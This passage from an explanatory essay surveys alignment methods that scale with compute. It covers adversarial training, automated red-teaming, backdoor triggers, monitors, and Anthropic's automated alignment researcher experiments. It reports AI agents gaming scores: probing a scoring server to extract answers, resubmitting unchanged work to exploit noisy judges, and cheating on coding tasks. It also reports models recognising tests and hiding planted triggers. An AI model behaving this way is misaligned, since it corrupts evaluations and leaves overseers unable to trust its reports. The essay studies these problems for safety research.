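Here $x$ is an input from the data $D$, $y$ is the right answer and $f$ is the model. $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of all rewritings $t$ that don't change the right answer, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The attacker maximizes the loss by picking the rewriting on which the model does worst, and the defender minimizes the average loss on these worst cases by choosing the model.

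If the reviewing model estimates a 90% chance that a faulty change is faulty, its loss is 0.11. Suppose a reassuring comment lowers that estimate to 67%, for a loss of 0.40, and splitting the fault across three files lowers it to 10%, for a loss of 2.30. Ordinary training on the original change would use only the loss of 0.11, while adversarial training uses the highest of the three, 2.30.

Developers can't try every rewriting, so they use the worst case their search finds. How well the method scales therefore depends on the resources the search requires and the cases it misses.

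### From hired testers to trained attackers

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), contractors searched for failures by rewriting snippets of text, sometimes with the help of software, until a classifier failed to detect that someone in the story would get hurt. Classifiers trained on a wider range of these attacks missed fewer cases. The cases they still missed seemed somewhat milder, but this finding rests on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier.

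Searching by hand for prompts that make a model break its rules takes a lot of work. When Zaremba and colleagues had 40 people test OpenAI's o1-preview, the testers needed roughly 1,600 attempts to find 100 such prompts.

A model can generate the attacks instead. According to *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), researchers first trained one language model to attack another in 2022, using reinforcement learning with a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. The number of attempts then depends mainly on compute.

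Newer methods train the attacker and the defender together. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compared this with training only one of them. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks soon looked nearly perfect, but it had overfitted and did poorly on unfamiliar tests. An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept succeeding, but only about 60% of its rewritten requests still asked for the same thing as the originals. Training both together produced a substantially more robust defender, because each improvement in the defender forced the attacker to try something else.

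The attacker and defender have to stay fairly evenly matched. *Learning to Attack and Defend* trains the attacker beforehand so that the defender doesn't dominate. The defender also needs a reward for answering harmless requests, since it could otherwise win every round by refusing everything.

The attacker's ability matters too. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. More capable models were better attackers, but their success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A developer who keeps using the same attacker will therefore find fewer failures in each new model, even if a stronger attacker could still find many. Some self-play methods avoid this problem by having one model play both sides, so the attacker improves along with the defender.

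People still have to decide what counts as a failure, and Zaremba and colleagues note that even human evaluators often disagree about whether an answer to a borderline request is harmful.

### Robustness across model sizes

Image recognition offers some evidence that adversarial training can make good use of compute. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 study that used much more data and larger models than earlier work and improved accuracy on attacked images by more than 10 percentage points. The best model still classified only 71% of attacked images correctly, compared with 83.9% of unaltered ones.

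For language models, the most detailed evidence comes from the research group FAR.AI. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Most of the tasks involved sorting text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. On these tasks, an attack succeeded if it changed the model's answer from right to wrong. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the text. The weakest attack chose the tokens at random, and the stronger ones used a guided search.

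Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably safer. On film reviews, one attack worked almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped models of every size resist attack. In each round, the researchers attacked 200 examples, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on an earlier version of the study, Gleave (2024) explained that a model trained without the ordinary data forgets its original task. The researchers also lengthened the attack's search as training went on, because a search of fixed length stopped finding failures. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks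 fell from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more compute, since each round cost more. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, estimated the size of both effects from the study's data on spam, using eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. If $N$ is the number of parameters, the training needed to cut the attack's success rate to 10% followed

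$$\text{examples} \propto N^{-0.42}, \qquad \text{compute} \propto N^{0.60}$$

A model ten times as large needs about 38% as many examples, but each example takes about ten times as much compute, so the total compute is about four times as large. Pretraining such a model takes ten times as much compute, because all the Pythia models learned from the same amount of text. The compute used for adversarial training therefore fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

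Adversarial training does not scale with capability under the strict definition, which keeps the method's compute fixed, because the same compute produces less robustness in a larger model. But a developer who devotes a constant share of a growing compute budget to it would end up with more robust models, and that is closer to how companies work.

The exponent of 0.60 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, which may have inflated the figures for small models and made the growth look slower than it is. For the four smallest models, which trained for the same number of rounds, the interval is −0.37 to 0.87. The models are all tiny by current standards, and sorting email is much simpler than what an AI assistant does.

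### What an attack costs

An attacker can spend more compute too. Let $D$ be the compute a developer spends on adversarial training and $A$ the compute an attacker needs per input to succeed 2% of the time. On a chart with logarithmic axes, Howe and colleagues found that the trend for each model size had a slope below 1, which corresponds to

$$A = k\,D^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If $s$ were 0.8, doubling $D$ would increase the compute an attacker needs by 74%, and multiplying $D$ by ten would increase it 6.3 times. Attacks would therefore succeed more often when both sides double their compute. Gleave also reported that the defence took orders of magnitude more compute than an attack, although a developer uses that compute once and an attacker needs more for each new input.

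The trend was more favourable to the defender in larger models. If this continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues offer this as a possibility, and the trend would have to hold far beyond the models they studied. Gleave points out that larger models are also more valuable targets, so attackers would have reason to spend more on them.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much compute it takes to make AI assistants give harmful answers. An attack that used the model's internal workings needed 20 times as much compute to reach a 50% success rate against a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion. But running the larger model takes about 14 times as much compute anyway, so most of the increase doesn't reflect better resistance. An attack based on ready-made wording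 took far less compute, and needed only 2.8 times as much against the larger model as against the smaller one. It still worked on 94% of requests to the larger model within ten attempts, compared with 99% for the smaller. An attacker can choose whichever working method needs the least compute, so making the more demanding attack harder provides little protection.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

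Adversarial training requires a developer to know roughly what kinds of attack to expect. Zaremba and colleagues tested a defence that doesn't require this knowledge, in which a reasoning model thinks for longer before it answers. They used o1-preview and o1-mini and did no adversarial training for the tasks in the study.

In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage that an attacker used to try to make it answer 42. Longer passages worked better, but at any given length, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model used more compute. The pattern was similar for misleading instructions on a web page that the model had to read.

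Results were less clear for requests for harmful information. Human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, but about 16 at each of the three levels in between. An automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules. The attacker would remove any sign of bad intent from a request, so the model's rules might allow an answer that the grader still counted as a failure. Extra reasoning can help a model apply clear rules, but people still have to write those rules.

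*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller, openly available models, but only if the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, longer reasoning made the models less robust. An attacker can also try to get a model to think less, though Zaremba and colleagues note that a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning.

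*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, for example from adversarial training. The two methods therefore seem to complement each other.

### Training a robust grader

Adversarial training can also protect a grader from the model it grades. McAleer proposes this in the talk that Brown gave on his behalf. One model, the generator, produces records of work designed to fool a second model, the discriminator, which has to tell cheating from honest work. In symbols, they play

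$$\min_{g}\max_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim h}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(g(\tau),\,y(\tau)\big)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a record of work, $h$ is the generator, $g$ is the discriminator's verdict and $y(\tau)$ is the truth about whether the record contains cheating. The developer would then use the discriminator to grade the supervised model during reinforcement learning, and later to monitor its work. This is a direct response to overoptimization, because the generator can find a weakness in the grader before the supervised model learns to exploit it.

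For example, the bank's generator might write a change that passes the tests it can see but doesn't work on any other input. A second, hidden set of tests would reveal this. If the discriminator had approved the change, training would correct the discriminator.

The method depends on knowing $y(\tau)$. Suppose the discriminator approves a change to the bank's fraud rules, and nobody can tell whether the change is sound. The developer then doesn't know whether to reward the discriminator for being right or the generator for fooling it. Brown therefore warns that the discriminator could become very robust on tasks with a ground truth and remain unreliable on others. The developer would have no direct way to check whether the robustness carries over.

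Several research groups have tested parts of this idea. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator learns to alter correct reasoning steps so that they become wrong but the reward model still accepts them. Whether the altered step is actually valid determines the reward for both models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) notes that earlier work of this kind was limited to tasks with rule-based checks, such as school mathematics. It applies adversarial training to more general reward models and reports that they became harder to exploit and gave better results in RLHF. In earlier studies, using several reward models together had only slowed such exploitation.

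Using a larger grader may not be enough to resist attacks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three reward models with about 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, all trained on 26 million comparisons. One kind of attack worked better the larger the model was, and the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

Developers can create more ground truth by planting faults in good work, since they then know where the faults are. This could extend the method to tasks with no automatic test, as long as someone can supply work known to be good. But Canale warns that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a grader's record on them could overstate its ability.

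### Failures the search can't produce

Adversarial training can remove only the failures that the search finds, or ones similar enough for the lesson to carry over. If the search can reach only a part $\mathcal{S}$ of all the possible rewritings $\mathcal{T}$, then

$$\max_{t\in\mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x)),y\big) \;\le\; \max_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x)),y\big)$$

Training lowers the left side but may not change the right side. Howe and colleagues tested how much robustness carried over when they changed the attack after training.

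| Attack used in training | Attack used in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guided search, string at the end | The same search with twice as many steps | Robustness carried over at every size |
| Guided search, string at the end | A weaker search method | Robustness carried over at every size |
| Guided search, string at the end | String placed 90% of the way through the text | Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stalled |
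| Guided search, string at the end | String at the start | Robustness did not reliably carry over at any size |
| Random strings | Guided search | Small models improved from above 95% attack success to below 75%, and large ones gained less |

Larger models were more robust to a modest change in the attack, which is some evidence that the method scales with capability. But moving the attack string to the start of the text defeated the training in models of every size.

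More training can't make up for a poor search either. In Canale's analysis, no model trained on random strings met the 10% target against the guided search, however much compute its training used. The best results were between 15% and 35%.

A developer who tests a defence only with known attacks can easily overestimate how well it works. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and others that tested 12 defences. The failure rates originally reported for most of them were near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time.

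Some failures occur only on a very specific input. Canale planted a hidden behaviour in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, making them give a hostile reply whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger. Safety training on ordinary prompts failed to remove the behaviour at four of the five sizes, but 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove it when half of the training prompts contained the trigger. This shows how easy the repair is once somebody knows the trigger. It doesn't show how well a search for the trigger would do, because the training didn't include one.

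Guessing the input that triggers a hidden behaviour could take years. If the trigger is three particular tokens in a row and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take about four years. A guided search can be much faster if inputs close to the trigger slightly change the model's output, but with a hidden behaviour they may not.

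Howe and colleagues point to search methods that alter a model's internal activity directly instead of its input. These methods find failures with less compute and might shift the balance towards the defender. Gleave expects that enough adversarial training will deal with attacks that rely on meaningless strings, because a model that understands the text well should be able to ignore them. He is less hopeful about attacks that resemble social engineering, which could become more effective as models pick up more patterns from their data.

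### Models that recognise the search

A model might also pass because it can tell it is being tested. Suppose it misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. Training on the failures could teach the model to stop misbehaving or to recognise more tests. If it learns to recognise 95% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.1% while the rate in real use stays at 2%.

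Brown raises the same concern about alignment training that covers only a few tasks, since a model could learn to behave well only on those. Some experimental evidence supports this concern. Canale cites work by Hubinger and others in which adversarial training could teach a model with a planted behaviour to hide its trigger, and in which such behaviours persisted most in the largest models. He also cites evidence that more capable models are better at telling tests from real use, although that study did not isolate the effect of size. The evaluations of Astra and Claude described earlier show that recent models often recognise tests, but they do not show that adversarial training caused this.

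Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognize by building them from records of real work and, as McAleer proposes, by spreading alignment tasks throughout reinforcement learning instead of adding a few at the end. They can also check a model's activations for signs that it recognizes a test, as Anthropic did with Claude, as long as they use those signs only for audits and not for training.

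## Replacing researchers' time with compute

Researchers have to design all these methods, run the experiments and fix whatever fails. AI agents can now do some of that work. If they could do all of it, a developer could get more alignment research by buying more compute, and even a method that takes many hours of skilled work, such as tracing circuits, might scale with compute.

Anthropic tested part of this idea twice in 2026. Both times, people chose the problem and a way to score the answers, and copies of Claude looked for solutions.

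### Nine agents and one score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April) had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The strong model had 4 billion parameters and the weak one 0.5 billion, and both had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The agents devised methods, trained models and shared findings on a forum. A server returned the performance gap recovered (PGR) to them, where 1 means the strong model did as well as one trained on correct answers.

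Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined work and about \$18,000, or \$22 an hour. The comparison favored the agents, because the people tuned published methods instead of inventing new ones, and two people can't work 800 hours in a week. The agents could also submit any number of answers, which can inflate the best score through luck.

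The agents did best when people gave each one a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools. Without these directions, they soon settled on similar ideas but still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers. People also chose a problem with a clear score, built the datasets and caught the agents when they cheated. Clark (2026) overlooks this work in *Import AI 454* by saying that the only meaningful role people had left in this research was to propose directions.

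The best method also worked on mathematics (a PGR of 0.94) and, less well, on code (0.47). The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on code. The researchers then tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

That method, which had reached 0.78 on the original task, uses the strong model's own judgments to correct the weak labels. On the production data, the signal from those judgments was too weak to help. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the judgments poorly, since they only had the model choose A or B in a single token. One failed transfer is limited evidence, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of their models and data.

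### Gaming the score

Some agents raised the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or figured out which model had written each program and how often that model was right. Some of these shortcuts also succeeded on the unfamiliar questions the researchers had set aside to catch them.

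Agents also extracted answers from the scoring server. An agent unsure whether A or B was correct could submit each in turn, with its other answers unchanged, and see which submission scored higher. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the test, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very low, about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught and concluded that people still have to inspect both the results and the methods.

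### Ten known failures

The second experiment was closer to everyday alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

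Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark $b$, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

They combined these values with a geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ values and takes the $n$th root. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the distance on three benchmarks would score 40%, compared with 57% for an ordinary average. Agents therefore had little to gain from neglecting one benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected any method that copied behaviour from a stronger model. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

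Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the distance, depending on the failure. For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human method scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities.

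These researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average researcher or the best one. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the distance and six researchers averaged 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

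Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence for dividing the work so that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine those methods. The cost makes this attractive. At about \$4 an hour each, five agents working for 48 hours cost \$960, not counting the chips that train the models, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost \$1,200.

Thirty agent runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that didn't, and giving five agents different human ideas didn't help either. This seems at odds with the April result, but these agents began with a shared survey of the literature, which may have given them enough starting points.

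The methods generalized fairly well. For all ten failures, the top method improved results on a benchmark the agents did not know about. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced nearly every failure in simulated conversations of up to five turns. Agents that worked towards a single benchmark, however, did not find methods that generalized.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is the study's most relevant result for supervising stronger models, but the score is a less independent test because Sonnet 5 was optimizing for performance on the same kind of simulated audit that produced it. The early version had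 also already received some alignment training.

### Why the claim covers only well-characterized failures

More hours of work by the agents led to better scores on all ten failures, so the method scales with compute wherever a good benchmark exists. New or very rare failures have no benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

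Slow experiments are another obstacle, because some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. If each test took three days, five agents would need 90 days to make 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

An existing test can also miss the failure it should find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an intermediate version of an Anthropic model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect this severe misalignment, so agents guided by them would have seen no problem to fix.

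A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues examined. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. None of the cheats became a reported result. But the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, and the researchers say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

This kind of cheating took over when the alignment team at Arcadia Impact set agents a more open-ended task, described in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. The agents had to gather evidence that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers and write a blog post about it, which an AI judge scored. The agents noticed that the judge's scores varied at random, so they kept resubmitting the same text, and after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. When the team told them to do better research, they mostly kept trying to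 raise the score instead.

In the team's most successful run, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, then made up harder tests of their own and solved the problem the team cared about. The three case studies suggest that a poor metric can be worse than none, though three are too few to establish a rule.

### Research that has no reliable score

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes running experiments, making particular models behave better, and conceptual research, which includes working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Anthropic's agents did the first two. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) mainly concerns conceptual judgments.

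They assume that the agents are not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of their own. Even then, they argue, automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe. A developer ultimately needs an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be scheming, and no benchmark can score that estimate.

Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts can agree on whether the answer is right, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, but it may still be easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't define "bus". The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge.

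One such task is deciding what an experiment implies about a future model. Researchers can't safely test a possibly misaligned AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer from the results.

Another is combining evidence. Suppose people start with a 50% probability that a model is scheming. Agents then produce ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the probability only falls to about 5%. An assessment that treated the papers as independent would then understate the risk about fiftyfold, even if every paper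 were sound given its assumptions.

Choosing which research to pursue is hard to supervise for the same reason, since people may not learn for years whether they chose well.

### Why reviewers might miss the errors

Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that agents' mistakes will be harder to find.

First, training on human approval removes the errors people notice. Suppose an agent's reports contain ten errors that reviewers would catch and ten that they would miss, and training removes nine of the first kind and one of the second. Reviewers now find one error instead of ten, so the reports look far better, but the number of errors they miss has only fallen from ten to nine.

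Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model taking it. Copies of one model share weights and training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes more often than different people would.

The volume of research adds to the problem, because reviewers in a hurry miss more and a larger body of evidence has more hidden connections between its parts. A solution for superhuman AI might also depend on arguments that people can't follow. In the April experiment, Wen and colleagues could still follow the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. At Arcadia Impact, however, the agents' descriptions of their work grew harder to understand as each run went on.

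In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. For much of the 19th century, physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. But a developer that wrongly judges a model safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. A developer could train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over to harder ones, but would need a way to check whether it did. Or the developer could use scalable oversight to break a hard judgment into easier ones, but existing protocols, including debate, lack a good way to combine the easier judgments when their uncertainties are correlated.

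The argument about correlated evidence is the strongest part of their case, because it applies even to careful work. They offer less evidence that reviewers miss agents' errors more often than human errors. Their examples from current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, are errors that people did catch. To measure the errors people miss, they propose having agents redo finished research projects without seeing the original results.

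### How much faster research could go

Even if the agents did their part perfectly, people would limit the pace. Let $h$ be the share of the work that people still have to do, and $s$ the number of times faster the rest becomes. By Amdahl's law, the whole project speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{h+\dfrac{1-h}{s}}$$

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and people have to do a fifth of the work. If agents do the other eight weeks' work in 0.8 weeks, the project takes 2.8 weeks, which is 3.6 times as fast. However fast the agents are, the two weeks of human work remain, so the project can't become more than 5 times as fast.

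| Share of work left to people | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once the project is down to 2.8 weeks, making the agents another ten times as fast shortens it only to 2.08 weeks, while halving the human work shortens it to 1.8 weeks.

The human work can also grow. If people spend one of their two weeks reading results and the agents run five times as many experiments, the reading takes five weeks. The project then takes ten weeks again, though it covers more experiments. Research stays labour-bounded to the extent that people have to read what the agents produce.

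Nobody has a good estimate of $h$. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says that his team spends only a very small fraction of its time on decisions that require research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. But *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people were still pivotal in creating benchmarks, especially in coming up with the ideas, and that agents were poor at locating cheats.

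This fits the August experiment, where human ideas made no difference because the benchmarks already existed. Wen and colleagues also expect the bottleneck to move from proposing ideas to designing evaluations. Automation may therefore remove most of the human work on a problem once a good test for it exists, but leave most of the work of building that test.

### Leike's easier problem

Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and co-wrote the April study, thinks that instead of aligning a superintelligence themselves, people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it. They could understand the model's work because it would be in their own field and at about their level. If people are capable of working out how to align superintelligence, such a model would be too.

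Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that building this researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence alone, they could build the researcher first and finish with its help, probably much faster. This plan might work even if people would fail alone.

Some evidence suggests that current models can be trusted with research. The AI Security Institute tested three Anthropic models in simulated research and found no sabotage, though it notes that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

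The main objection to Leike's argument is that an easier problem can still be too hard to check. Before people can trust a model's judgment over their own, they need evidence that it judges well on the tasks they judge badly. Leike accepts that alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, and that his team made little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite considerable effort. He suggests letting models try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results. Replication would filter out lucky findings, but it wouldn't expose a mistake that every copy of the model makes. A reader commented on his essay that researchers make small judgments throughout a project, such as what to plot, so nobody can check them separately from the rest of the work.

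People also know less about an agent than about a colleague. Carlsmith points out that researchers usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to get things right. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because doing so would reduce their reward.

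Carlsmith proposes first automating the research that experiments or formal proofs can check. Agents could do a huge amount of it, including work on better oversight, and people could use the results to evaluate conceptual research. Anthropic chose the April problem partly because a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields could help train agents on tasks that are harder to evaluate. The production test did not yield such a method, but Carlsmith's approach is sensible because each stage makes the next easier to check.

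The plan requires time between stages, and Carlsmith considers a shortage of time one of the most serious ways it could fail. In *AI #193*, thezvi reports that Anthropic warned in its filing for a public share sale that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress.

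## What the distinction implies for research bets

People who fund alignment research have to choose among these methods before anyone knows which will work. Sutton's bitter lesson suggests a simple rule, to back whatever can use more compute. The full argument runs as follows:

1. Compute grows faster than expert labour.
2. A method that improves with compute will therefore overtake one that depends on expert labour.
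3. The thing that improves is the property people want, such as honesty.
4. Funders should therefore back compute-scaling methods.

### How much compute a method will get

There is strong evidence that compute is growing faster than the technical AI safety workforce. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, capacity would grow about 390-fold over five years, compared with 2.6-fold for the workforce.

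OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world as a whole, but Epoch AI expects that pace to become harder to sustain within a few years. Once the top companies hold a much larger share of the world's chips, their growth will depend on total production, and investment in AI is already approaching \$1 trillion a year. Compute would probably still outgrow the supply of experts, though by a smaller margin.

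A growing budget also doesn't guarantee more compute for each check. Suppose the bank spends a tenth of its computing budget on reviewing code and the rest on writing it. If the budget triples, the amount of code and the compute for reviewing it both triple, so each change gets the same amount of review as before. Automated review would not improve, but human review would get worse, so automated review is still the better choice. A method that uses compute in training can gain more, because the developer trains the model once for any number of outputs.

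### When one method overtakes another

Suppose a labour-bounded method leaves an error of 3% on a fixed amount of work, and a compute-scaling method leaves 12%. If the labour-bounded method's error stays the same, the other method catches up after

$$t = \frac{\log(E_C/E_H)}{\alpha\,\log r}$$

years. $E_C$ and $E_H$ are the starting errors of the compute-scaling and labour-bounded methods, $r$ is the yearly growth in compute, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly compute reduces the error. The table starts from growth of 3.3-fold a year and an error that halves with each tenfold rise in compute.

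| Change to the example | Years until the methods are equal |
|---|---|
| None | 3.9 |
| Compute only doubles each year | 6.6 |
| Tenfold compute cuts the error by a fifth, not a half | 12 |
| The error can't fall below 4% | Never |

Irving told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. After three years, the compute-scaling method in the first row would still have an error of 4.1%. If the amount of work grew during that time, the labour-bounded method would fall behind sooner, so a funder has to estimate both trends.

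The rule also assumes that compute can replace labour, but methods often need both. Suppose a project needs one careful human label for every hour of computing and starts with 1,000 of each. After three years at the growth rates above, it has about 36,000 hours of computing but only 1,770 labels, so it can't use 95% of the computing. Real methods are less rigid, but when compute and labour complement each other, rapid growth in compute is a reason to spend money on labour.

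### Mistakes in the target

The assumption that the method improves the right thing is the weakest part of the argument. Optimizing against a fixed judge can raise the reward while accuracy falls, and sparse autoencoders can reach a lower loss without finding the true features. In Irving's example from Go, a program that trains only against a weak opponent learns moves that work only against weak players, then loses badly to a strong one.

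The developers of the Go program AlphaGo had a similar problem, according to Irving. It seemed superhuman when it played itself and its past versions, but a human then beat it easily. After the developers changed the training, it beat the human. Such mistakes are tolerable in capability research because they produce a weak model, which people eventually notice and fix. A mistake in aligning a superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct it.

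Irving imagines that both kinds of research fail 20% of the time. A developer who could try again after each failure would need 6.25 attempts, on average, to get five successful generations. If a single failure were fatal, the chance of getting through five generations would be 33%. Sutton's lesson comes from fields where researchers could try again, so it is a less reliable guide to alignment.

### High-compute alignment

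McAleer, whose slides Brown presented, also wants alignment to use more compute, but his reason is how developers now train models. Developers used to give a pretrained model modest alignment training, and he thinks they understood alignment fairly well in that setting. Heavy reinforcement learning now produces agents that are more capable, more focused on goals and harder to align. He doesn't think a little alignment training at the end will be enough, and he expects these agents will eventually outsmart the smaller models that monitor them. So he wants alignment training to run throughout reinforcement learning and to improve with compute as the agents do.

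Brown disagreed with parts of this as he presented it. He thinks greater capability worsens familiar problems such as reward hacking but doesn't create a fundamentally different problem. He also thinks a smaller, weaker model may be able to monitor a stronger one, because monitoring is easier than doing the work, though he accepts that McAleer's concern is valid.

Which side is right about monitors greatly affects how much compute monitoring takes. The compute a language model uses per token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. A monitor as large as the model it supervises would therefore use about as much compute to read all of the model's work as the model used to produce it, while a monitor 1% of that size would use about 1% as much.

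There is some evidence for each view. In the experiment by Coffey and colleagues, a monitor less than 1% of the seller's size could warn buyers about a faulty car. But that monitor could read the seller's reasoning, and OpenAI's Astra writes down less of its reasoning. When Engels and colleagues had models hide faults in programs, those models improved faster than their overseers. Brown is probably right about misbehaviour that is obvious from the text, and McAleer is probably right about misbehaviour that a monitor could find only by understanding the work as well as its author does.

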